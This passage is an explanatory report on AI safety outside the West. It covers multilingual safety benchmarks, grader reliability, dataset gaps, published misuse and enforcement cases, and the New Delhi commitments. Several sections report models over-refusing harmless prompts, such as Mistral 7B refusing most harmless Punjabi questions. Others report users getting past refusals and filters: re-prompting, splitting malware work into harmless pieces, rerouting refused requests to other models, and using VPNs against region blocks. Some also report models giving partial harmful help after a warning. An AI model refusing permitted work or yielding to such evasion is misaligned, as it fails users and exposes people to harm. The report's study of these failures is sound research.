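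| All tasks, Swahili | 51% | 20% |
| Harmful fraud requests, English | 56% | 44% |
| Harmful fraud requests, Swahili | 39% | 19% |

Both agents did badly even in English. They did somewhat worse in Swahili overall, but much worse on harmful fraud requests, where the smaller model refused 12 of 64 tasks, compared with 28 in English.

Some of the variation between languages probably comes from how the tests were run, though. On 13 fraud tasks with hidden instructions, the larger model passed all 13 in Swahili, 4 in English and 1 in Chinese, but it is unlikely to be that much safer in Swahili. Different people graded each language, and translated tools sometimes broke.

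The overall pass rate is also hard to interpret because it combines safety with competence. An agent that can't use its tools fails harmless tasks even if it is safe. Kenya's testers found that the smaller model often asked for more information instead of refusing, and that it answered in Swahili only 74% of the time. The French team recommended reporting results for each kind of task separately.

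The institutes also tried two models as graders. On fraud tasks, their grades differed from people's 12% and 16% of the time in English, and about 30% and 38% of the time in Swahili. The models tended to be too lenient in most languages. A developer that relied on automated grading in Swahili could conclude that its agent was safer than it was.

*Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), from the International Network of Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, gives the original publication date as 17 July 2025, so newer agents may do much better than these results show.

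### Can a filter apply a local rule?

A classifier that works well in English may work badly in Yoruba. *UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) tested eight safety classifiers and seven general-purpose open-weight models for this problem. Each had to read a conversation and decide whether the chatbot in it had followed a set of written rules.

The test began with questions from 155 experts in six African countries, including doctors, teachers, religious leaders, bankers and lawyers. One question is about a belief among some young Nigerian smokers that their age protects them from harm. GPT-5 turned each question into five to eight rules for a chatbot. Two other models wrote one conversation in which the chatbot obeyed the rules and one in which it broke them. Google Translate put the rules and conversations into African languages.

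The table shows F1 scores for five of the 15 models, out of 100.

| Model | All in English | African-language conversation, English rules | All in an African language |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 98.4 | 83.1 | 80.6 |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 98.5 | 87.6 | 76.5 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (20B) | 97.3 | 84.9 | 78.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (120B) | 95.1 | 81.5 | 52.0 |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 50.2 | 44.5 | 37.6 |

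Llama Guard did poorly even in English, partly because it has fixed categories and can't adapt to new rules. The other models did well on the English version. Translating the conversation lowered Llama 3.3's score by about 11 points, and translating the rules as well lowered it by another 11. A developer can avoid the second drop by keeping its rules in English, even when it applies them to conversations in Hausa.

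Poor translation may explain some of the remaining loss. On an automated quality scale, the translated rules averaged 93 out of 100 in Swahili but 43 in Igbo. Abdullahi and colleagues dropped every test pair that scored below 70, including 290 of the 388 Igbo pairs, and excluded the Tumbuka language. This improved the test but left only 39 pairs in Nyanja, the language with the highest error rate when everything was translated. Native speakers checked the translations of 20 pairs in each of four languages, out of the ten that remained.

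UbuntuGuard provides less evidence about unfamiliar harms than its origins suggest. A classifier doesn't need information about young Nigerian smokers' beliefs if it is given a rule that explains how to respond. This is a good reason to write detailed local rules, but a filter with only a one-line ban on hate speech has no such guidance on "tugeges".

### Inconsistent answers and over-refusal

In *IndicSafe*, Pattnayak and Chowdhuri (2026) compared answers to the same 500 prompts in 12 South Asian languages. Researchers with regional expertise wrote the prompts in English on topics including religion, politics and caste, and native speakers translated them. Ten models produced 60,000 answers, and GPT-4o labelled each one safe, unsafe, a refusal or ambiguous.

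For a given model and prompt, all the translations received the same label only 12.8% of the time. That sounds alarming, but the measure is very strict. If an answer had an independent 84% chance of getting its usual label in each language, all 12 labels would match only

0.84^12 ≈ 12%

of the time. The guidelines also counted a clear refusal as safe under one label and as a refusal under another, so two equally harmless answers could count as a disagreement. The 12.8% is good evidence that behaviour varies with language, but it doesn't mean that models become dangerous in nearly nine cases out of ten.

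The rate of unsafe answers varied widely by model: 1.0% for Grok 3, 2.6% for Claude Sonnet 4, 20.7% for GPT-4o mini and 49.5% for Qwen 1.5. Qwen 1.5 and Mistral 7B, both small and already old, produced about half of all the unsafe answers. The overall rate of 18.7% is therefore a poor guide to how often a leading chatbot would give someone in Chennai an unsafe answer.

A quarter of the prompts were harmless, such as a question about the capital of Kerala. Models refused 4–9% of these, but Mistral 7B refused 61.6% of them in Punjabi. Refusing harmless questions makes a model less useful and doesn't necessarily make it safe. Mistral also gave unsafe answers to 45.5% of all prompts.

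Sensitive subjects are harder for models than geography. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a test for Southeast Asia, found that models often fail to separate sensitive content from content that is clearly safe or clearly harmful. For example, someone asking about a religious taboo may want to respect it or to provoke a crowd. A test with only clearly safe and clearly harmful content would miss this problem.

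Counting refusals isn't enough either. *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* (2026) points out that an answer without a refusal may be harmful, confused or a safe redirection. Vij, Chua and colleagues describe an earlier joint exercise on ordinary chatbots in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026). They found that models avoided direct rejections in French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi, where a flat "no" can seem rude. A grader looking for the equivalent of "I can't help with that" could therefore count a polite refusal as compliance.

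### Four causes of a low score

Suppose a model does worse in Swahili than in English. It may understand Swahili poorly, or the test may contain bad translations. It may understand the request but have learned to refuse such requests mainly in English. Or the request may involve a local harm that the model wouldn't recognise in any language. A single score mixes all four causes, along with any mistakes by the grader.

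LILT's *Multilingual Evaluation Surface*, a test of ability rather than safety, compares models' scores on machine-translated tasks with their scores on tasks that LILT had checked and adapted to local culture. Models scored an average of 20.7 points higher on the adapted tasks. LILT sells translation, so it has an interest in this result, and adapting the tasks may also have made them easier. But Vij and colleagues also concluded that literal translation is not good enough. According to *SEA-Guard* (2026), machine translation works badly for many Southeast Asian languages, and the resulting data often omits culturally sensitive subjects.

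A model's weak grasp of a language often shows in its answers. Vij and colleagues found more invented or garbled text in Farsi, Telugu and Swahili than in languages with more training data. A tester could also ask the model to explain a request in English before grading its response. If the explanation is wrong, the tester can learn little about safety training from a failed response.

When a model understands the request and still helps, safety training is a more likely cause. In the same exercise, some answers in Swahili, Telugu, Malay, Cantonese and Mandarin began with a warning and then gave partial harmful instructions, so the models had evidently recognised a problem. Safety also lagged slightly in Mandarin and Japanese, although models have plenty of text to learn from in both languages. However, both models stayed within about 10–15% of their English results in every language.

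The effect of unfamiliar harms is the hardest to isolate. In *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past*, Said and Sani (2025) wrote prompts about Nigerian harms, including "Yahoo-Yahoo" (a type of online fraud) and locally made guns, and tested GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 on these harms in English and Hausa. Every model gave safe answers to fewer than half of the prompts in each of the four categories. Two of the three were slightly safer in Hausa than in English, so poor Hausa can't be the main reason those two gave unsafe answers.

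Said and Sani blame the models' failures on safety training built around Western threats. This is plausible, but their prompts were deliberately difficult, and they didn't test a matching set about American or European harms. The models might have failed just as often on those. Said and Sani also suspect that Claude did better in Hausa because it refuses when it is unsure. They didn't include harmless prompts, so they couldn't check whether it also refuses legitimate requests in Hausa.

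A better design would vary the language and the harm separately. For example, it could use 100 requests about familiar scams and 100 about local scams, all equally serious and direct. Native speakers would write each request in English and Swahili, and people would grade the answers. The invented results below show how many requests a model refuses.

| | English | Swahili |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar scams | 98 | 93 |
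| Local scams | 80 | 60 |

Changing only the language reduces refusals by five, and changing only the scam reduces them by 18. The model refuses 60 local scams in Swahili, 15 fewer than the 75 expected if the two effects simply added up. Those 15 may be scams that it can recognise only if it knows both the language and the place, perhaps because they depend on local slang. To separate language skill from safety training in the effect of changing the language, the tester would still need to check what the model understood.

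Existing tests fill in parts of this table. Gaikwad's experiment translated familiar harms, while Azime and colleagues used African scenarios in English and African languages. The two used different graders and prompts, so their numbers can't be combined in one table. IndicSafe varies the language but keeps the harm the same, so it is useful for finding inconsistency between languages but not for measuring how much local knowledge a model lacks.

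### Twenty datasets, one language at a time

Many tests, and much of the data for training filters, come from collections that cover a dozen or more languages. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*, an August 2026 audit, examined 20 datasets for Hausa, Swahili and French, some of them multilingual. It treated each language within a dataset as a separate "slice" and assessed 25 slices: seven in Hausa, ten in Swahili and eight in French.

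Test results are best assessed one language at a time because quality can vary greatly within a dataset. Native speakers may have written the French prompts, while the Hausa prompts were machine-translated and one person checked a few. A developer can accurately report testing on "14 languages" and still have very little evidence for one of them.

The audit compared papers with the files that researchers had released. One paper describes 986 Hausa prompts, but the auditors found only 300 available. Another Hausa project advertises 17,150 labelled tweets but never released them. Four apparently separate Swahili datasets draw on some of the same tweets, so a model that does well on all four hasn't passed four independent tests.

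Abdullahi and colleagues removed pairs with low translation scores from UbuntuGuard's test set, which reduced the Hausa pairs from 468 to 278. The auditors wrongly write that UbuntuGuard kept Hausa rules whose average translation score fell below its own threshold. Abdullahi and colleagues didn't score the separate training set, so poor Hausa translations may remain there.

The table shows what the auditors found for six kinds of harm. "Native" means that people originally wrote the material in that language.

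| Harm | Hausa | Swahili | French |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | Native | Native | Native |
| Harassment | Native | Native | Native |
| Extremism | None | Native, in part | Translated only |
| Misinformation | Translated or synthetic only | Native | Translated only |
| Self-harm | None | Adapted from English only | Native |
| Sexual content | Translated only | Adapted from English only | Native |

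The gaps don't depend only on how much text exists in a language. Swahili has native data on misinformation because researchers collected tweets around a Kenyan election, while the auditors found none in French. The auditors didn't search exhaustively, so they may have missed some datasets, and only one person assessed each slice.

Neither Swahili nor Hausa has native data on self-harm or sexual content, and the auditors found no Hausa data on self-harm, not even translated data. The Kenyan fraud tasks don't cover these harms, although someone could easily read "tested in Swahili" as covering every kind of harm. People in distress often hint at suicide instead of naming it, and the hints differ between languages. A translated English prompt can test whether a model understands the Swahili word for suicide, but not whether it would recognize the indirect phrases a teenager in Mombasa might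 use.

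## Are the rules enforced outside the West?

OpenAI and Anthropic have closed accounts over misuse in Kenya, Mali, Bangladesh, Indonesia and many other countries, so they enforce their rules outside the West some of the time. It is hard to tell how often, because the companies describe a few dozen striking cases a year and publish very little about the rest.

### How a case comes to light

Most enforcement starts with software that flags conversations or unusual account activity. Google uses both automated systems and human review. It notifies users who break its rules, and after repeated violations it may remove their access to its AI products or restrict their Google accounts. Google's examples of misuse include fraud, child sexual abuse and attempts to get past safeguards, but not hate speech or election deception, which its policy also prohibits.

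Investigators handle the larger operations. They link accounts, look for matching posts elsewhere online and try to work out who is responsible. Sometimes an outsider points them to a case, which seems to matter especially in Africa. Anthropic found seven of the nine influence operations in its September 2026 report through its own work. It found the other two, in Kenya and the Central African Republic, after receiving tips. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a Russian operation aimed at sub-Saharan Africa, which OpenAI started to investigate after a lead from Meta.

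The tip about the Central African Republic came from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary group Wagner. A Russian-speaking operator in Bangui, the capital, used Claude to produce daily content for Radio Lengo Songo, a station Wagner founded. Claude also wrote staff contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to Russia. The operator asked Claude to name real people as militants, to provoke security action against them. Claude refused, and the operator then attributed the claims to anonymous sources instead.

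Three cases are too few to prove that developers' own detection is weaker in Africa. But each tip came from an organisation that already had a reason to watch the people or platforms involved. If no such organisation is watching a campaign, the developer's own systems would have to detect it.

### Thirty-five published cases

The tables below include 26 cases from Anthropic's September report and nine from OpenAI. Seven of the OpenAI cases appeared in February 2026. The other two come from OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) and *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026).

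Each operation that a company labels separately counts once. It belongs to the country whose government it served, if the company identified one, and otherwise to the country where the operators worked. Its targets are the people it mainly tried to deceive, watch, hack or rob. The count leaves out work on weapons and biology, which had no identifiable victims yet, and rival laboratories' copying of Claude, which mainly harmed Anthropic.

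| Operators | Influence | Surveillance | Hacking and espionage | Fraud | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 1 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 8 |
| Russia | 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| Iran | 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Cambodia | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Elsewhere in Africa, Asia, Latin America or the Middle East | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| France | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Not stated | 1 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 5 |
| Total | 14 | 10 | 7 | 4 | 35 |

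| Main targets | Influence | Surveillance | Hacking and espionage | Fraud | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa, Asia, Latin America or the Middle East | 7 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 14 |
| Europe or North America | 1 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| Both | 6 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 11 |
| Not stated | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Total | 14 | 10 | 7 | 4 | 35 |

A different classification rule would move several cases. For example, the operator in Bangui counts here as Russian. But no reasonable rule would make these cases mainly Western, because at least 25 of the 35 operations had many of their targets outside Europe and North America.

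More than half of the cases involve China, Russia or Iran. Their governments do run many such operations, and they are also the ones that American companies and their official partners have most reason to look for. OpenAI's earlier reports show a similar pattern. *New OpenAI Report* (Kurko, 2025) lists China, Russia, North Korea, Iran, Cambodia and the Philippines as the countries behind the ten campaigns in one of them. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) adds fraud networks that probably came from Myanmar and Nigeria.

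None of the 35 cases clearly involves ethnic incitement, mobile-money theft or militia recruitment, though a few are similar. In one, a scam network in Cambodia lured Indonesian men to a fake dating service and made them pay for a series of "missions" by bank transfer or digital wallet. In another, an operator aligned with the Chinese government used Claude to write to people in Syria in the local Arabic dialect. The operator was recruiting informants rather than fighters, and offered them money to report on Uyghur units in the new Syrian army.

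In the third case, a scam network near Poipet, a Cambodian border town, used ChatGPT to make false advertisements for "chatter" jobs with free flights and accommodation. The network also used ChatGPT to record workers' debts and fines and to translate conversations, some of which referred to apparent detention and escape attempts. OpenAI couldn't establish what had happened to any particular worker, but saw signs of human trafficking. The use of AI by scam centres that hold their workers captive is therefore fairly well documented in Cambodia, while in Africa it is only a plausible fear.

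The tables and these near misses don't measure how common any harm is, because Anthropic chooses cases that are notable and novel. A thief in Nairobi who asks for one polite refund message won't appear in a threat report, whether or not Anthropic closes his account. A developer also can't publish a case it failed to notice or recognise as misuse. If its systems mistook an insult in Kikuyu for a joke, its report would look the same as if nobody had asked for the insult.

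### What 1.45 million bans reveal

Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) gives a much larger number, 1.45 million accounts banned between July and December 2025. The company received about 52,000 appeals and overturned 1,700 bans.

Anthropic doesn't break these figures down by country, language or rule. The total covers violations of the usage policy, the terms of service and the policy on supported regions, so it combines people who planned violence with people who only connected from an unsupported country. A network that opens thousands of fake accounts can also inflate it. Only child sexual abuse has a separate figure. Anthropic sent 5,005 pieces of content to the American clearing house for such reports.

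The European Union's Digital Services Act requires Anthropic to publish a separate report on moderation, enforcement and complaints for certain features of Claude.ai. Anthropic lists no equivalent report for Africa, Asia or Latin America.

The figures on appeals are hard to interpret too. About 3.6% of banned users appealed, and 3.3% of the appeals succeeded. If 3.3% of all bans were wrong, Anthropic would have banned about 47,000 accounts by mistake. The true number may be much lower, since an innocent user is more likely to appeal than a spammer with many accounts. But it could be higher if reviewers reject good appeals or if many innocent users never appeal. Someone who relies on Claude in Hausa, for example, may not be able to argue their case in English. Appeal success rates by language would help show whether that happens.

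A breakdown of bans by country would be of limited help, because people who misuse AI often hide where they are. Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, reached Claude through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore or Japan. A simple table of bans by country would have listed most of these accounts under those two countries.

### Who can complain?

Suppose a trader in Kisumu receives a message saying that her neighbours plan to attack, and she suspects someone wrote it with AI. She can't tell which model wrote it, or whether any did. Even if she guesses the right model, she doesn't have the account name or the conversation, and the developer may struggle to find one short message among billions.

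Anthropic and Google explain in their accounts of enforcement how users can appeal after losing access. Those accounts don't cover how someone harmed by another person's use of their AI can complain, which languages their reviewers read, or whether the companies have local partners who could pass a complaint on.

The outsiders who get through to AI developers tend to be large companies or specialist investigators. The published tips in the 35 cases came from OpenAI, Meta, its messaging service WhatsApp and All Eyes on Wagner. No Kenyan, Malaysian or Indonesian organisation appears among them, although some may have helped without public credit. Kenyan fact-checkers and researchers already collect false quotes and doctored videos, so they would be obvious partners. But they see the finished posts, and only a developer can check whether its model produced them.

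Incident databases, in which researchers collect reports of harm from AI, could fill some of this gap, but they depend mostly on English-language news, as Gaikwad pointed out. A false rumour in Hausa is therefore unlikely to enter one. Developers who use these databases to decide what to test next will learn most about places that already get the most attention.

### Facebook in Myanmar and Ethiopia

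Social media companies faced this problem before AI companies did. Facebook's rules already banned hate speech when millions of people in Myanmar came online in the 2010s, many of them mainly through Facebook. In 2017 the army drove more than 700,000 Rohingya, a Muslim minority, into Bangladesh. United Nations investigators later found that people had used Facebook to spread hatred against the Rohingya, and they called the company's response slow and ineffective.

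Facebook had few people who could apply its rules in Burmese. Reuters reported in 2018 that in early 2015 only two of the people reviewing problematic posts spoke the language. Facebook's software also handled Burmese poorly. Its automatic translation turned one post that urged people to kill Muslims into a remark about a rainbow. Many phones in Myanmar also used a non-standard way of encoding Burmese letters, which made it harder for programs to search the text.

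In September 2017, chain messages on Facebook Messenger in Myanmar spread the kind of rumour that usage policies struggle with. Some warned Buddhists that Muslims were about to attack, while others warned Muslims about Buddhists. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, later said that the company's systems had detected the messages. Civil society groups in Myanmar replied in an open letter that they, not Facebook's systems, had found the messages. They had alerted Facebook through personal contacts after the messages had been circulating for days.

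In 2018 Facebook admitted that it hadn't done enough to stop people using its service to incite violence in Myanmar, and by the end of the year it had about a hundred Burmese-speaking reviewers. But it was slow to apply the lesson elsewhere. Internal documents that became public in 2021 showed that Facebook had no classifiers for hate speech in Amharic or Oromo, Ethiopia's two most widely spoken languages, although it considered the country high-risk.

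In November 2021, during the war in Tigray, gunmen killed Meareg Amare, a Tigrayan chemistry professor, outside his home in the Ethiopian city of Bahir Dar. Facebook posts had named and accused him. His son says that he reported the posts before the killing and that Facebook left them up. The son sued Meta in Kenya, where a contractor moderated Ethiopian content, and in 2025 a Kenyan court allowed the case to go ahead. Meta has said that its rules prohibit incitement and that it employs people with local expertise.

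Facebook's rules would have allowed it to remove the worst posts in both countries, but it had too few people and programs that could read them, and local people had no quick way to alert it. AI developers start with an advantage on the first problem, because their classifiers run on models that can already read Amharic and Burmese, though imperfectly. They are probably worse off on the second, because normally only the user and the developer can see a request to a chatbot. Meareg's son could at least see the Facebook posts and report them.

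### Seeing the request but not the result

A social media company usually discovers a campaign once its posts are circulating. An AI developer may see it while someone is still planning it, and planners can be frank about what they are doing. OpenAI found that people in the Cambodian network gave their occupation as "scammer" when they asked ChatGPT for tax advice. The man behind the false news in Bangladesh wrote that nobody knew it was fake, which is clearer evidence of intent than a moderator could have got from his videos alone.

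But the developer can't see where the text goes once the user copies it. OpenAI traced six posts that a Russian-linked user had generated with a single prompt. One had more than 150,000 views and another had 57. The first came from an account with over 600,000 followers, and OpenAI couldn't have known that from the prompt. In countries where people get much of their news from radio or private messages, even a thorough search of the internet may miss the audience. The broadcasts in Bangui reached more real people than most of the fake accounts in Anthropic's report did.

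A refusal also doesn't mean that the harm stopped. In October 2025 a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, who soon became prime minister. ChatGPT refused. Later that month the user asked it to polish a report on the same campaign. The campaign had evidently gone ahead without OpenAI's help, and OpenAI learned of it only because the user returned.

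Refusals don't always last. Claude refused to produce a weekly report for a Chinese operation against protesters and petitioners, but after further prompting it named ten private citizens for police "control". Claude also refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian operator who made malware, but the operator had more success after splitting the work into harmless-looking pieces. Anthropic acknowledges that its safeguards performed unevenly in such cases.

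### Where a ban doesn't reach

The surveillance case in Mali shows that a ban can achieve little once the work is finished. The consultant, probably based in Bamako, used Claude to do most of the engineering for Lakana 360, a surveillance system built for the state intelligence service. It was designed to monitor about 25 million SIM cards on all three of the country's mobile networks, and to write a dossier on any phone number without the court order that Malian law requires. Anthropic banned the consultant, but the system runs on the agency's own computers with a local AI model, so it doesn't need Claude. The group in Yemen that worked on missiles had also built simulation tools that run offline.

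Developers can't monitor or block people who run open-weight models on their own computers. The Chinese law enforcement user described operations that ran DeepSeek and Qwen, two families of Chinese open-weight models, on local machines. These models may refuse some requests, but a skilled user can retrain them to refuse fewer.

Country restrictions are another limit, though developers intend them as a safeguard. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in China, Russia or Iran, and OpenAI doesn't allow access from Russia. These restrictions keep out many ordinary people, such as an Iranian student who wants help with an essay, but the operators in the published cases got around them with VPNs (services that disguise a user's location), foreign phone numbers or accounts bought from resellers. When Anthropic suspects an account is in an unsupported country, it can demand proof of identity and ban users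 who don't provide it.

Resellers make enforcement harder because many customers share the same accounts. One ban may remove a biologist, a spammer and a student without revealing who any of them was, and the reseller can open new accounts. In one case involving virus research, Anthropic banned every account it had linked to a platform serving dozens of scientists in unsupported countries, but the operator was back within days. When Claude would refuse a request, the platform sent it to a competitor's model instead. The platform had reached Claude through a service that stores no content, so reviewers had little to read afterwards.

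Stolen API keys, the codes that let a company's software use a model, cause a similar problem. One hacker used stolen keys to attack European political parties for a month, and the activity appeared to come from the keys' owners. A developer that reacts too quickly could cut off a hospital in Lagos because someone in another country stole its key.

Some people don't know which company's usage policy applies to them. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and returned Claude's answers as their own. One DeepSeek customer was an engineer building a tool for a Chinese police bureau to compare people's movements with police records. The engineer had chosen a Chinese model and never agreed to Anthropic's policy, but Claude answered the requests. Anthropic could ban the accounts that DeepSeek used, but it had no direct way to warn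 or ban the engineer.

Ordinary apps create a milder version of this problem, since the AI developer may see only the app and not its individual users. A Kenyan lender that builds a debt-collection assistant on Claude can stop an abusive employee, but the lender itself may be responsible for the abuse.

### Which models do misusers choose?

Better enforcement by OpenAI and Anthropic would achieve little if misusers outside the West mostly used open-weight models. It is unclear whether they do, because the evidence comes from OpenAI's reports on ChatGPT users and Anthropic's reports on Claude users. Someone who used only a downloaded copy of Qwen would not appear in either company's reports.

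Many operators in these cases used several models at once. The Russian operation in Africa wrote its articles with ChatGPT and apparently used Google's Gemini for images. The Chinese dating-app studio ran its fake personas on Claude and used other companies' models to make pictures and suggest replies. The former Boko Haram members whom Juelich interviewed also named several chatbots. Their accounts are especially useful because they didn't come from an AI company, though they concern only one conflict.

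Some operators take safeguards into account when they choose a model. A researcher planning risky experiments on bird flu used two of Anthropic's weakest models because the company's filters blocked such work on the stronger ones. Anthropic judged that Claude gave only limited help as a result. Such filters are useful against dangerous research that needs a very capable model. A propagandist who wants fifty slogans in Hausa loses less by switching to a weaker model, provided it writes Hausa well enough.

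Many operators still use the large commercial services, even when doing so takes effort. The Bangladeshi propagandist kept switching between Claude accounts, and Iranian officials registered with foreign phone numbers. They presumably thought Claude was better or more convenient than a model they could run themselves. As long as such operators keep using these services, the large developers can catch a good deal of misuse outside the West, though they will catch less as open-weight models get better at Bengali and Persian.

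## What would close the gaps, and at what cost?

Adding a word to a usage policy takes almost no effort, as Anthropic showed when it added "caste" in November 2026. This is the easiest remedy but also the most disputed, because people disagree about whether longer policies make anyone safer.

### Short rules or long ones

In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith generally prefer judgment to strict rules for the model's behaviour, and their argument also suits usage policies. A short ban on inciting hatred protects a clan the policy's writers have never heard of as much as a group with a lobby in Washington, and it is harder to evade than a list.

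*Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World* (Mustafa and Wu, 2026) argues that when a list of harms omits one, developers can hardly tell whether their systems resist it. Azime and colleagues drew up their African list because existing ones were not designed with Africa in mind. Some people make the same argument about whole countries. *India Should Build Own AI Safety Framework, Not Copy US Pact* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) reports that experts want India-specific rules on deepfakes and cyberattacks.

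Experiments with automated moderation give some support to the second side. *Open-Domain Safety Policy Construction* (2026) describes a program that searches the web and drafts detailed rules for a particular subject. A moderation model did better with these rules, which in several subjects were about as useful as rules written by experts.

But detailed rules can be fragile. *Case as Judge* (2026) warns that small changes in a policy's wording can change a model's decisions about the same content. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) concludes that written instructions alone are too unstable to rely on and need thorough testing. A developer that added a sentence about clans might therefore improve its classifier's decisions about Somalia but worsen them elsewhere.

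The two sides are partly talking about different documents. Users have to read the policy, so it should be short, while the guidance for reviewers and classifiers can run to hundreds of pages. Naming a harm in the policy is most useful when a reader could reasonably doubt that the general rule covers it. Clan hatred and recruitment by undesignated militias pass that test, but mobile-money fraud doesn't.

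### Examples instead of word lists

Reviewer guidance could include pairs of local examples that show the same word used in different ways, such as "tugeges" in a joke about a politician's supporters and as abuse of Kikuyus. A list of banned words alone becomes outdated, as Meta's did.

*Case as Judge* proposes replacing the written rule with a library of past decisions. A program compares each new message with the stored cases, and every case that is similar enough casts one vote for its label. When a word's meaning changes, moderators can relabel the old cases without retraining a model. This would make updates faster, but someone would still have to notice the change. If a joke and an insult use nearly the same words, the program would retrieve cases of both, and their votes could cancel out.

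*SingGuard* (2026) describes a filter with more than 80 built-in types of risk. Operators can add regional rules without retraining it. A Kenyan phone company could add rules about false refund claims, but a ministry could just as easily add one about insults to the president.

Outsiders can rarely check such guidance. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) set out to test AI moderators with the policy of Bluesky, a social network, but Bluesky doesn't publish the detailed rules its human moderators follow, so the researchers had to use an outside moderation service's rules instead. AI developers could at least publish which regions and harms their guidance covers.

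### Tests that local people write

The phone industry has already shown some interest in African safety tests. GSMA's *African Trust & Safety LLM Benchmark* came from a competition in which 320 people submitted more than 42,000 attempts to make models misbehave. The organisers kept 4,216 after removing duplicates and attacks that didn't work reliably.

A third of the final set is in Swahili and 3.3% is in Amharic. Hate and harassment make up 6.1% of it. If the categories are spread evenly across languages, the set has only eight or nine Amharic prompts in that category. Models also judged the entries, although Kenya's testers found that automated grades often differed from people's in Swahili. The competition probably found many real weaknesses, but it doesn't measure how often models fail on ordinary requests, because the organisers kept only the attacks that succeeded.

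In India, Bhat, Hamna and colleagues tried a slower method in *Samiksha*, testing models in 11 languages with help from local communities. According to the Collective Intelligence Project's *The Road to the India AI Impact Summit*, the team began by interviewing civil-society organisations about what people in their field might ask a chatbot. Workers who knew the local languages then wrote the questions. The project collected more than 25,000 questions in six fields and over 100,000 human judgements of the answers.

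These questions concern subjects such as health and farming, not misuse. But a developer could use the same method to learn about misuse by interviewing other people, such as staff on a phone operator's fraud desk, who know which false refund claims are circulating this month, or peace monitors in Kitui, who know which insults have preceded fights.

Few tests of this kind exist for safety. Of the 27 safety tests that Mustafa and Wu reviewed, only seven centred on low-resource languages, compared with nine of ten tests of ability. Eighteen did not account for dialect or for people who mix languages in one sentence, as many Kenyans do. Mustafa and Wu also found that the tests that draw on the most local knowledge tend to be narrow, expensive and far removed from how companies run their filters, while the cheap synthetic ones cover many languages but seldom include local harms.

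A list also isn't neutral just because local people wrote it. One Indonesian test has seven categories absent from the standard lists, including regional separatism and misinterpretation of Pancasila, the state's founding philosophy. A model trained to refuse anything in those categories might refuse a peaceful essay on Papuan independence. Developers should therefore consult people from minority groups as well as people in the capital.

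### What thirteen companies promised in New Delhi

On 19 February 2026, at the India AI Impact Summit, thirteen developers signed the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. They promised to publish anonymised findings on how people use AI and to strengthen their testing across under-represented languages and cultures. *For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and India's Sarvam AI among the signatories, and The Asia Group's *India's AI Trajectory* also lists Google and Microsoft.

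The promise to test models in multiple languages is vague. According to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Announcement of New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments* (2026), India's technology minister announced two commitments but then read out four, three of which were versions of this promise. He mentioned no deadline, measure of success or oversight. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* quotes the ministry's description of the aim as "effectiveness" across languages, cultures and uses. A company can therefore keep its promise by testing whether its model gives good advice about wheat, for example, without testing whether it can be misused.

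Most of the visible work is of that kind. When Anthropic opened its office in Bengaluru, it announced tests on farming and law in Indian languages, which it said it intended to make public. It had already gathered better training data in ten of these languages, including Bengali and Urdu. OpenAI's *Introducing IndQA* describes a test of 2,278 questions on Indian culture in 12 languages, written with 261 Indian experts. That test predates the summit and, like Anthropic's tests, doesn't measure misuse.

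Google and Microsoft are among the partners in something closer to a safety test, a set of more than 7,000 prompts that combine text and images, according to MLCommons' *The Performance and Representation Gap* (2026). Regional partners developed and checked the prompts, which came from four places. MLCommons' *AILuminate Multimodal* says the work covers Hindi, Tamil, Malay, Korean and Japanese, but still calls the set a pilot.

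MLCommons has been late before. In February 2025, insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases AILuminate LLM v1.1 with French Language Capabilities* reported that MLCommons would release a Hindi version of its main test that year. In July 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* still listed Hindi as a planned language. The Forum is an industry body whose members include OpenAI and Anthropic.

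The Forum's paper cites the New Delhi commitments and sensibly recommends reporting results by language and type of harm rather than as one combined score, and checking automated graders separately in each language. But it covers only weapons and cyberattacks. Two months later, Anthropic's and OpenAI's system cards still gave no safety scores by language, although publishing them would cost almost nothing.

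The companies have kept part of their commitments, which would be hard to break. In *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All* (Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues, 2026), four civil-society researchers call the commitments an essential first step but warn of a "mere box-checking exercise". They want companies to publish detailed results regularly and let independent researchers test models without legal threats. Tech Policy Press' *The Multilingual AI Gap Is Not Closing* objects that adding a language to a model doesn't give its speakers any say over the model.

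The largest AI developers have also weakened key voluntary safety commitments, according to a report by the Future of Life Institute campaign group that Axios describes in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

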